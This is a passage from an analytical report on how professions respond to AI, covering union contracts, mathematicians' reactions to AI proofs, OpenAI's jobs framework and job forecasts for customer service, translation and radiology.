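3. They offered their expertise to the search companies, which mostly went their own way.
4. They helped develop scholarly search tools and came to see themselves as people who connect readers with useful material.

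Many librarians had already built searchable databases of their own collections, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the slow start. Nelson and Irwin call this a paradox of expertise. People who know a job well notice what a new tool does badly, and they may overlook how many customers will be satisfied with it anyway.

An assessor who had read only the early articles would have predicted lasting indifference, and early reactions to AI could be just as misleading. The third stage is also a warning for professions that hope to guide AI companies from the inside, because expertise gives them little influence if a company thinks it can manage without them.

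The study describes the transition as a success, but journal articles come from librarians who stayed in the profession and cared enough to write. We can't learn from them how many others left, or whether the new identity saved any jobs. Redefining an occupation helps its members keep their income only if someone pays for the redefined work.

### Hidden use

In Anthropic (2025), Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each, and researchers analysed the transcripts with AI's help. The sample consisted of 1,000 people from many occupations, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists.

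| Group | What they reported |
|---|---|
| General workforce | 86% said AI saved them time, 69% mentioned stigma around using it and 55% were anxious about its effect on their future |
| Creative workers | 97% said AI saved them time, 70% mentioned trying to manage colleagues' judgement and all wanted to stay in control of their work |
| Scientists | 91% wanted more help from AI, but 79% of interviews raised concerns about trust and reliability |

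People generally kept the tasks that defined their professional identity and gave AI the routine ones. But in practice, creative workers often let AI do some of the identity-defining work too. One artist, who was supposedly guiding the AI, described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

A quarter of the anxious people in the general sample set limits on their use of AI, or about 14 per cent of the whole sample, since 55 per cent were anxious. One teacher, for example, always wrote their own lesson plans. Others took on different work, and an interpreter was preparing to leave the field. A fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and never told anyone about their own use of it.

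The 69 and 70 per cent figures measure how many people mentioned stigma, not how many hid their use of AI. But someone might hide it to avoid losing work. Suppose AI saves a copywriter work worth $500 a month, and colleagues who found out would stop passing on jobs worth $800 a month. Using AI openly would leave the copywriter $300 a month worse off. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, hidden use brings an expected gain of $500 − 0.2 × $800 = $340 a month.

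When many people keep quiet about using AI, their occupation looks more hostile to it than it is, because colleagues hear mostly from those who condemn it. An assessor should therefore compare what members say publicly with anonymous surveys and usage records. Even in anonymous answers, people may describe their use of AI too favourably. In Anthropic's interviews, 65 per cent of participants said that AI mainly assisted them, but only 47 per cent of the tasks in Claude conversations fitted that description.

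Anthropic recruited its participants on platforms for paid online work, and the participants knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. Both facts probably made the sample friendlier to AI than the average worker. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people like using Claude, which it sells. If anything, this makes the amount of stigma that participants mentioned more convincing, because the company had little reason to exaggerate it.

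### Resistance and sabotage at work

*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,005 employed Americans by Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Forty-five per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back, and only 16 per cent thought their employer was adopting AI for its real business value.

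Surveys can count much milder acts than deleting files as "sabotage". A 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, found that about a third of employees admitted to sabotage, which included refusing to use AI tools. Companies like Writer can use such results to argue that their customers need better products and training. An assessor should ask what people did before concluding that an occupation is in revolt.

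Lichtenberg suggests that smaller pay rises explain the resistance, citing an analysis in which the investment company Apollo found slower wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily. That is plausible, but Apollo didn't ask workers why they resist. In the Software Finder survey, people who resisted AI earned $65,645 on average, while those who embraced it earned $81,526. Managers and other people with secure, well-paid jobs may be more willing to adopt AI, so the gap doesn't show that resisting it lowers pay.

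### Artists, writers and programmers

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Generative AI Angers Artists but Not Writers* observed that artists were furious about AI, programmers were thrilled and writers seemed oddly calm. Its author, himself a writer, offered two reasons for the calm. First, image generators could imitate an artist's recognisable style, and such a style matters less in most writing. Second, people notice a wrong word or an invented fact more readily than a small flaw in a picture, so AI pictures satisfied buyers sooner than AI text did.

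The essay describes these as personal impressions, and later events contradicted them by showing that writers could be as angry as artists. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, and their demands included limits on AI. That September, the Authors Guild and a group of well-known novelists sued OpenAI for training its models on their books.

The explanation that writers were calm because AI text wasn't good enough has held up better than the prediction. Writers became angrier as the text improved, as the explanation implies. The mistake was to treat a temporary weakness of AI as a lasting difference between two occupations. However, the strike was also about pay from streaming, and the lawsuits were about copyright, so neither measures only how writers feel about AI doing their work.

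"Writers" is also too broad a category, since novelists and people who write product descriptions have very different buyers. One reader of the essay suggested that how people are paid might matter more than their art form, since many writers had salaries or regular commissions while artists often worked for weeks on a piece that might not sell. If so, a salaried graphic designer should be calmer about AI than a freelance one. Reactions varied even among visual occupations in Anthropic's interviews, where visual artists and game developers reported both high satisfaction and a lot of worry, while designers were mostly frustrated.

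The four questions work fairly well for programmers. Programmers have automated parts of their own work for decades, and many see themselves as problem solvers rather than people who type code. A client or employer can often test whether a program works without asking who wrote it. But some programmers see writing elegant code as central to their craft, and enthusiasm may fade as beginners find it harder to get hired. Programmers who use AI heavily aren't necessarily happy about it, since they may use it mainly to keep up with colleagues who do.

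### What Hollywood's unions won

Screenwriters and actors have an advantage over most creative workers because the major studios bargain through one alliance, and a strike can stop the studios from making films and series. The writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 led to the first substantial rules on AI in their contracts. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 per cent of the writers who voted approved their contract.

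Under that contract, studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The rules therefore protect writers' credit and choice without banning AI.

Both unions reached new four-year agreements in 2026 without a strike. The writers' union's summary, WGA (2026), describes the changes for its members, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes those for actors. A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real actor, while a "synthetic" is an AI-generated character that looks human but isn't recognisable as any real person.

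| Issue | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI in scriptwriting | No AI as writer, no compulsory use, disclosure to writers | Unchanged |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train commercial AI | No duty to notify the unions | The company must notify the union and discuss the licence, including any payment, if asked |
| Synthetics in human roles | The producer must notify the actors' union and bargain | Producers also say they don't intend to use one unless it adds "significant additional value" |
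| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent required, pay open to negotiation | At least the daily rate for actors, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |

Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that writers approved their deal by 4,282 votes to 456. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of voting actors approved theirs, but only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted. The actors' result is therefore weak evidence of how satisfied actors are in general.

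The rules are weaker than a ban. A studio can argue that almost any synthetic adds significant value, and it has to discuss a training licence but not pay for one. But if a studio breaks the rules on synthetics, the actors' union can seek damages greater than the wage a human actor would have earned. If damages were limited to that wage, a studio could break the rules, get caught and be no worse off than if it had obeyed.

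TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) also describes a new ban on using replicas to replace actors during a strike. The ban may matter more than its modest wording suggests, because a strike puts little pressure on a studio that can keep working with replicas of the strikers.

The actors' union used prices as well as prohibitions in its 2025 deal for commercials. SAG-AFTRA says an advertiser who uses an actor's replica to generate a performance must pay 1.5 times the normal session fee. If the session fee is $1,000, the replica costs an extra $500, so it is worth using only if avoiding filming saves more than $500.

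Such contracts bind only the companies that sign them. An independent producer who makes an entire film with AI needs no actors, so has no reason to negotiate. If audiences come to accept those films, union members could have good contracts with studios that make fewer and fewer productions.

### Mathematicians after the AI proofs

Few people outside mathematics can judge a new proof, and hardly anyone buys one. Other mathematicians decide whether it is correct and interesting, and their opinions affect who gets published, hired and promoted. In 2026 AI took over much of the work on which mathematicians had judged one another.

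In July a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra, days before the main mathematics congress. Howlett (2026) reports in *The summer AI ate math* that Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had created a crisis in "our mathematical values and practices". In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read all 17 million lines of the proof's computer-checkable code.

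Mathematicians have responded in almost every way in the table above.

Many mathematicians use AI openly. Avigad (2026) says in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that many now routinely ask ChatGPT or Claude to help them prove theorems. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* of having used AI to understand ideas better, and would be thrilled with it if progress could stop there.

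Others are redefining the job. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, a proof that nobody can read leaves most of the work undone. Thurston died in 2012, before the recent advances in AI theorem proving, so his view was not a response to them. Universities rewarded theorems anyway. Howlett notes that, until recently, a result like the AI disproofs of that summer could have won a young mathematician a sought-after academic job.

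Some mathematicians refuse to use AI at all. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) argues that typing a prompt doesn't make someone an author or a mathematician, and predicts that people who publish AI-generated papers will permanently lose their reputation among those who don't. The new Association for Human Mathematics had 1,008 members on 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). Of these, 654 had pledged to do their research without AI. Headlines such as *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* ("more than a thousand mathematicians pledge not to use AI") overstate the number who made the pledge by about half.

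A larger group wants rules for using AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) has 4,445 signatories and the support of the International Mathematical Union. The signatories ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for every result they publish and give credit only to humans, and they oppose training AI on mathematical work without consent. Signing is easier than giving up AI, so the numbers don't measure exactly how opinion divides, but they suggest that moderate rules have broader support than refusal.

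A few mathematicians have left the profession. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team just after he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes his view that AI will very soon be far better than professional mathematicians at their current work.

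Professional norms against using AI may encourage people to hide their use of it, though hidden use is hard to count. If colleagues punish anyone who admits to using AI, as Lazić expects, a young mathematician has a strong reason not to follow the Leiden Declaration's rule on disclosure. A profession that wants its members to disclose their use of AI probably has to tolerate some of that use.

Lazić's prediction that AI users will never get permanent jobs seems too strong. It would come true only if most hiring committees shared his view, and several of the field's most admired members recommend AI. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* compares two successful collaborations, one that excluded AI on ethical grounds and one that relied on it. For now, colleagues respect both kinds of work.

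Mathematicians have a protection that commercial illustrators lack, because they judge one another's work and can decide that a readable human proof deserves more credit than an unreadable one from a machine. But universities and governments pay their salaries. If those funders conclude that AI can supply the theorems they need, mathematicians' agreement that understanding matters won't be enough to protect their jobs.

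### Is it really about money and consent?

A sceptic could say that identity explains very little. People fear losing their income and are angry that companies trained AI on their work without asking, but they talk about craft and humanity because it sounds nobler than talking about money.

There is a good deal of evidence that job security and pay also shape how workers respond to AI. Workers in the Software Finder survey feared being replaceable. Hollywood's contracts are largely about consent and pay. Even in mathematics, Baker observes that the people panicking are students and researchers without permanent posts. If an attack on their identity were the whole problem, tenured professors should be panicking just as much.

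But some people with little income at risk object strongly. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners publicly criticised the AI industry's approach to their field in September. They are among the most secure mathematicians in the world, so they probably aren't objecting out of fear for their own salaries. They may worry about their students or their own standing, though, and they have a grievance about the use of published proofs as training data. Secure people can also refuse AI at less risk to themselves, so finding more refusers among them wouldn't prove that they care more about identity.

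Doctors who face the same technology want to keep different tasks, depending on which ones they find meaningful. This suggests that identity affects which tasks people defend, even if money has more influence on how hard they fight for them.

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the task that AI takes while keeping income and consent the same. They could randomly give illustrators one of two AI tools that save equal amounts of time. One does the drawing and the other prepares files for printing. Half of each group would also get a long-term income guarantee and a tool trained only on work that artists had agreed to license. The researchers would then record who actually uses the tools. The results might look like this:

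| Terms | Refuse the drawing tool | Refuse the file tool |
|---|---|---|
| Usual terms | 60% | 20% |
| Guarantee and licensed data, if only money and consent matter | 5% | 5% |
| Guarantee and licensed data, if identity matters too | 40% | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but comparing the two tools under the guarantee would be decisive, and none of the studies above does this. A cheaper study would compare freelance illustrators with salaried ones who do the same kind of drawing, but it would be less convincing because people who choose a salary may differ in other ways.

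Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to use income and consent to predict how strongly members will react, and identity to predict which tasks they will defend and what kind of settlement they will accept. Money may satisfy a voice actor whose main complaint is unpaid copying, but it probably won't satisfy Lazić.

### How the response changes the threat

Resistance can change the rules that buyers have to follow. After an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood appeared, the Oscars excluded synthetic actors and scripts that humans didn't write, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). A studio that wants an Oscar now has a reason to hire people even where AI would be cheaper. The same article reports that members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in an indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning.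 If enough actors did refuse, producers would have to offer better terms or do without the scans.

Members can also influence what buyers want. Fans who hear illustrators object to AI pictures may start asking how a publisher made its covers. Tao thinks that companies tried to redefine the mathematics profession as the production of proofs. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that mathematicians "have more influence than they think". Abbott described this kind of contest over public opinion, and its outcome could affect whether universities keep paying for human understanding.

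Refusing to work with AI can backfire when someone else is willing to do the work. If illustrators won't correct AI pictures, a client's marketing staff may learn to do it and gain their own claim to the work. Using AI secretly is risky too. A translator who uses it to finish a ten-hour job in four can keep charging for ten hours until clients discover how quickly the work now goes, and then the price may fall suddenly.

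Warnings about an occupation's future also affect how many people enter it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley in which Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and researchers that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated. Suppose an occupation needs 1,000 new people a year and AI reduces that to 800. If warnings deter 400 of the usual 1,000 entrants, employers will be 200 short and the remaining entrants will find work easily. If warnings deter only 100, there will be 100 more entrants than jobs. So an accurate forecast of falling demand can be bad career advice once enough people have acted on it.

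## Putting the answers together for three occupations

OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework is the most complete published rule for combining several of these answers into one verdict on an occupation. Richmond introduced it in April 2026 and used it to sort 921 American occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by exposure, demand elasticity and human requirements (legal, relational or physical reasons to keep a person in the job).

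### How the framework sorts occupations

The exposure measure uses the 2023 labels and gives full weight to tasks that need added software. For the other two measures, Richmond used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to classify each occupation's human requirement, if any, and to estimate how much more of the work people would buy over two to three years if its price fell by 10 per cent.

The sorting takes three steps:

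1. If AI can help with less than about half of the work, the occupation will see less immediate change.
2. Otherwise, suppose AI makes workers 10 per cent more productive at the exposed tasks. If the extra demand would create more jobs than the productivity gain removes, the occupation may grow.
3. If it wouldn't, the occupation will reorganise when a person is still required, and faces a higher risk of automation when nobody is.

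| Group | OpenAI's examples | Share of jobs | Working time AI could help with | Working time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | Lawyers, accountants | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| May grow | Tutors, financial advisers | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
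| Less immediate change | Electricians, plumbers | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

*The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) applies the method to Europe and finds a similar split, with 14 per cent of jobs in the riskiest group. It also states the cut-offs. An occupation needs an exposure of at least 50 per cent to pass the first step, and one with no human requirement still counts as reorganising if its predicted job loss is half a per cent or less. The half-per-cent cut-off is a very fine distinction to draw with estimates from a language model.

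### How far to trust it

Asking the questions in this order is sensible and separates occupations that would get similar exposure scores, such as lawyers and data-entry clerks. The evidence that the resulting groups are right is much weaker.

Richmond treats the heavy use of ChatGPT in the riskiest group as support for the framework. Use there is 3.7 times as high as in the group with the least predicted change, but AI could also help with 3.3 times as much of the work, which accounts for most of the difference. As a share of what is possible, use is higher in the growing group (31 per cent) than in the riskiest one (26 per cent). OpenAI says that use in the riskiest occupations is about three times that of the workforce as a whole, but averaging the four groups by their share of jobs gives a ratio of only 1.8.

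The records also don't show who is using ChatGPT, because Richmond matched conversations to tasks without knowing anyone's occupation. Axios nevertheless describes them as showing that vulnerable workers already use AI. A café owner's request for ChatGPT to sort receipts counts as use in bookkeeping, so the same figure could come from bookkeepers working faster or from clients who no longer need a bookkeeper.

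Unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in three of the groups and by 0.6 points in the group with the least predicted change. These figures don't support the framework, but they don't refute it either, because many things affect unemployment and the figures leave out graduates who have never found a first job. Richmond says the categories are not forecasts of job losses, which is properly cautious but makes it hard to say what result would count against them.

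The language model's ratings are a further weakness. In the European version, the model rates demand for travel agents as elastic and predicts that lower prices will expand it. Cheap online booking did expand travel, yet most American travel agents' jobs disappeared. The model estimated how much more of the output people would buy, which is little help in predicting who will produce it. The test also assumes a productivity gain of only 10 per cent, and a much larger gain could exhaust demand.

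Richmond acknowledges that the framework does not account for how tasks fit together in a job. It also leaves out customers who prefer dealing with a person, as well as strikes, boycotts and other actions workers might take. Because OpenAI sells the technology, outside researchers should repeat the ratings with other companies' models before governments rely on the results.

An assessor can fill some of these gaps by estimating how many people a job will need at the end of 2031 for every 100 who do it in late 2026. The assessor will have to guess several inputs, but writing them down at least shows which ones matter.

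### Customer service representatives

The United States had 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, with median pay of $21.53 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. They answer questions, process orders and handle complaints. Arizona State University's career guide, *Customer Service Representatives*, also lists working out charges, changing address records and referring unresolved complaints to other departments. An AI agent with access to the company's systems can do most of this, and the occupation's observed exposure is already about 70 per cent.

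The bundle is mostly weak, because companies that refer difficult complaints to another department have already separated them from routine enquiries, and an AI system can make the same referral. The exceptions are companies like the one in Hangzhou, where nobody can tell at the start of a conversation whether it will be delicate.

AI handles the simpler tasks and leaves customer service representatives with callers who are angry or have complicated problems. In theory this raises pay, but representatives learn the job in two to four weeks. Even if the remaining work takes three months to learn, plenty of people could do it.

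Richmond's model gives support work an elasticity of 1, which would normally keep employment the same. That is too optimistic here because when support becomes cheaper and quicker, people ask more small questions, and AI can answer most of them.

The company buys the service, and the caller has to accept what it chooses. If AI saves $5 a call and losing a customer costs $200 in profit, AI is worth using unless it drives away more than one caller in 40. Customers' preference for a human voice protects jobs only if they act on it, which is hard when every competitor uses AI too. The law adds little protection, although some states require a licence to give information about insurance or finance.

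Representatives have little power to resist the changes. They can't use licensing to keep others out of the job, and employers can replace them quickly. Unions, where they exist, may win notice periods or retraining, but most people who dislike the changes will probably leave, as many do anyway.

For the forecast, suppose routine enquiries take 60 of every 100 hours and grow by a quarter, and AI saves a tenth of the time on difficult cases.

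| Share of routine hours AI takes over by the end of 2031 | Routine jobs | Difficult jobs | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56 | 36 | 92 |
| 50% | 38 | 36 | 74 |
| 75% | 19 | 36 | 55 |

The middle row seems most likely, because many companies are slow to connect AI to old systems. **Prediction: about a quarter fewer jobs by the end of 2031, little change in pay after inflation, and less than half as many openings.**

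This forecast is far more pessimistic than those of the bureau, which expects a 5 per cent fall by 2035, and ASU, which expects no change. But the bureau also forecast a 5 per cent fall for the decade after 2022, when there were 2,982,900 representatives. By 2025 the number had already dropped by 11 per cent. AI may not have caused the whole drop, since companies also moved calls abroad and customers to websites.

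Most of the loss could happen without dismissals. The bureau's figures imply that nearly 12 per cent of representatives leave the occupation each year, so only about 54 of every 100 would remain after five years if nobody replaced them. Employers could reach 74 just by hiring fewer replacements. Openings would fall from the bureau's projected 289,500 a year to roughly 130,000, and the people hurt most would be those who need a job that requires no degree.

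### Translators

Official American figures combine translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $60,170, and projects growth of 2 per cent by 2035. In 2017 the bureau forecast growth of 18 per cent between 2016 and 2026, to 80,300 jobs, as the language-industry news site Slator reported.

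The recent decline is concentrated among the self-employed. Slator gives the bureau's figures for 2023 as 78,300 jobs, 32 per cent of them self-employed. By 2025 the self-employed share had dropped to 28 per cent. The number of self-employed therefore fell from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. One would expect this if clients can stop ordering work more easily than employers can reorganise a job, although some freelancers may have taken permanent posts.

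AI can now draft a translation of almost any ordinary document. The bureau says computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That claim looks out of date for business texts in widely spoken languages, but it is more convincing for poetry, or for languages with little written material to train on.

For most documents the bundle is weak, because the translator receives a text and returns a translation. It is stronger for literary translators who discuss a book with its author, and for localisers, who adapt a whole product to another country and need to know how the product works.

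AI takes over the task that translators spent years learning. Their remaining work is often post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Doing this well still requires knowing both languages, so untrained people can't simply replace them. But if post-editing is twice as fast as translating and clients pay 60 per cent less per word, a translator's hourly income falls by a fifth. Clients can insist on such a price when many translators are competing for less work.

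Most clients are free to use AI without a translator. The bureau notes that translators typically need no general certification, though most states require court interpreters to be certified. Richmond's European version lists linguists among the occupations with a legal or accountability requirement, citing multilingual legal interpretation. That reasoning holds for courtroom work but not for someone who translates hotel websites.

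Translators tend to see finding the right words as central to their work, so losing that task to AI is likely to hurt them more than you would expect from the income figures. But most work for separate clients and can't withhold anything those clients need. Some will use AI without saying so, some will specialise in law or medicine, and many will leave the profession.

Here is one set of guesses for 100 translators of written text:

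| Kind of work | Jobs now | Change by the end of 2031 | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business documents | 50 | Clients give 60% of the work to AI alone | 20.0 |
| Contracts, patents and medical texts | 35 | Translators work twice as fast by correcting AI drafts, with an elasticity of 0.5 | 24.7 |
| Books and advertising | 15 | A tenth of the work disappears | 13.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 58.2 |

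With milder assumptions, 77 jobs remain. (Clients give AI 40 per cent of ordinary documents, correcting drafts is 1.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.8, and books and advertising lose nothing.) With harsher ones, 40 remain. (The figures are then 80 per cent, three times as fast, an elasticity of 0.4 and a loss of a fifth.)

**The prediction for written translation is about 40 per cent fewer jobs by the end of 2031, a fall of 10 to 25 per cent in freelancers' hourly income after inflation, and very few openings for beginners.** Ordinary turnover would not be enough to produce this loss of jobs. If translators leave at the rate the bureau's figures imply for the whole category, about 8 per cent a year, 66 of every 100 would remain after five years with no hiring, and at least eight more would have to leave.

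The official total could hide most of the job losses among translators because it also counts interpreters. Upwork (2025) reported rising demand for interpreters, and the bureau expects video calls to create more work in American Sign Language. If interpreters make up half of the category and their number grows by 5 per cent, the total falls by only 18 per cent. Interpreters have some protection in courts and hospitals, but much less in business meetings, where a mistake usually does little harm and software can translate speech as people talk.

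### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, Markus' Academy lists radiology among the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts the rise in demand for radiologists at 26 per cent. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the prediction was wrong.

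Estimates of radiologists' pay vary, but all are high. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives an average of $571,000 for 2025. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* gives an average of $609,684, up 6.6 per cent. Wagedex's *Career Outlook*, which republishes official data, gives a median of $420,860.

The number of radiologists is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 in May 2023, and Wagedex gives 26,770 for May 2025. A 16 per cent fall during a hiring boom would be very odd. The 2023 count has a standard error of about 1,700, so chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. ASU's *Radiologists* estimates 32,450 jobs in 2025, which suggests that the lower count missed people. Some evidence for a shortage concerns a different occupation. The 600 missing workers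 in Jones's *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026) are imaging technologists, who operate the scanners.

Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading images. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, put urgent scans first and draft preliminary interpretations. Hinton's mistake was to predict the number of radiologists from that ability without considering the rest of the job, the demand for scans or the law.

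Radiologists also consult surgeons, talk to patients, supervise staff and decide which scan a difficult case needs, so the bundle is fairly strong in a hospital. It is much weaker for a radiologist who works from home, reading scans overnight for distant hospitals, and a forecast for the whole specialty may be badly wrong for that person.

Reading images is radiologists' expert task, so losing it completely would threaten their pay. They would lose about a third of it if it fell to the median for all physicians, which was $275,930 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For now they keep the expertise because, as Wu warns, nobody can safely delegate a task to AI without understanding it well enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

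Older populations and new uses for imaging help explain the growing number of scans. Lower prices have little to do with it, since most patients don't pay the full cost. A licensed physician has to take responsibility for the report, and a missed cancer can kill the patient and cost the hospital millions, so hospitals have good reasons of their own to keep radiologists.

Radiologists are likely to welcome AI as long as it clears their backlog. AuntMinnie reports that they are among the heaviest users of AI in medicine. In *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, Siddiqui (2026) urges them to help create AI models as well as use them, though Siddiqui has ties to a company that sells tools for doing so. Radiologists would probably fight a proposal to let AI sign reports, or to let nurses sign them with AI's help, and unlike translators, they have licences and professional bodies to help them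 resist.

Suppose hospitals want 110 radiologists for every 100 they have now, reading scans takes 60 per cent of radiologists' working time, and AI makes reading 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2031. The work per scan then falls by a fifth. If the number of scans grows by 4 per cent a year, hospitals will want 107 radiologists at the end of 2031 for every 100 they have now.

| Change to these assumptions | Radiologists wanted for every 100 now |
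|---|---|
| None | 107 |
| AI makes reading twice as fast | 94 |
| The number of scans stops growing | 88 |
| AI issues reports alone for half of the reading work | 80 |

**The prediction is for up to 5 per cent more jobs by the end of 2031, pay that at least keeps up with inflation, and good prospects for people already in specialist training.** The number of trained people limits growth more than demand does.

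The prediction is of little use to somebody choosing a career. Medical school takes four years, and internship and residency take another three to nine. A student who starts in 2027 will begin work as a specialist between 2034 and 2040, or later with a fellowship. A student who followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed out on a very well-paid career. The same advice is harder to dismiss in 2026, because AI is much better and the student would need the job to last until the 2070s. A cautious student could choose a branch of radiology that includes procedures on patients.

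### What would reverse each forecast

The same assumptions show how much would have to change before employment stopped falling, or started to.

| Occupation | Forecast for jobs | Answer that matters most | Single change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | About −26% | Employers can separate routine enquiries from difficult ones | AI takes over less than 15% of routine hours |
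| Translators of written text | About −42% | Clients can use AI without asking anyone | Clients order almost four times as many expert-checked translations when the price halves |
| Radiologists | 0 to +5% | A physician must answer for every report | AI issues reports alone for more than 13% of the reading work |

The forecast for translators is the hardest to reverse. Even a law requiring a qualified person to approve every business translation would leave only about 74 of the 100 jobs, because approving a draft takes less time than writing one.

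Radiologists have the best prospects of the three, but also the most fragile. Allowing AI to report common scans, such as routine chest X-rays, without a radiologist could be enough to turn a shortage of radiologists into a surplus. A state could grant this permission in stages, as Utah is doing with prescriptions.

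## Comparing predictions with what has happened to jobs and pay

Nobody can check those three forecasts before the end of 2031, but the best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2013. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

### The 47 per cent estimate

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, retrace how Frey and Osborne reached this figure:

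1. With a group of machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each. They decided that computers could do so in 37 of them.
2. They chose nine characteristics that they thought made a job hard to automate, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. A statistical model then learned how these characteristics related to the judgements about the 70 occupations.
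3. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. Occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 counted as high-risk, and 47 per cent of American workers were in them.

The predictions depend on the 70 judgements, and some of them were poor. The group decided that computers could do all the work of accountants and auditors, which includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. The model also gave higher risks to jobs that need more manual dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to automation. As with today's exposure scores, the share of jobs at high risk also depends on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that it would be 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with one of 0.9.

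Other researchers soon produced much lower figures. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, took into account that people with the same job title do different tasks. They estimated that 9 per cent of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later estimated 14 per cent on average and 10 per cent for the United States.

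The lower figures don't show that Frey and Osborne were wrong. According to Coelli and Borland, the 9 per cent estimate is low mainly because the survey behind it sorted jobs into only 39 broad groups. Suppose half the workers in a group face a risk of 90 per cent and the other half a risk of 10 per cent. The group's average is 50 per cent, so none counts as high-risk. The 14 per cent estimate also leaves out many jobs just below the cut-off. Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, in which Frey and Osborne respond to these studies, notes that another 32 per cent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 per cent.

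### How the high-risk occupations fared

Most of the high-risk jobs still exist, but Frey and Osborne asked what technology could do and declined to predict how many jobs would disappear. A fairer test is whether the occupations they ranked as risky did worse than the others.

Employment grew more slowly in occupations considered at high risk of automation than in others. Coelli and Borland found that between 2013 and 2018, American employment grew by about 7 per cent in high-risk occupations and 11 per cent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) found growth of 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones across 21 countries over roughly the same period.

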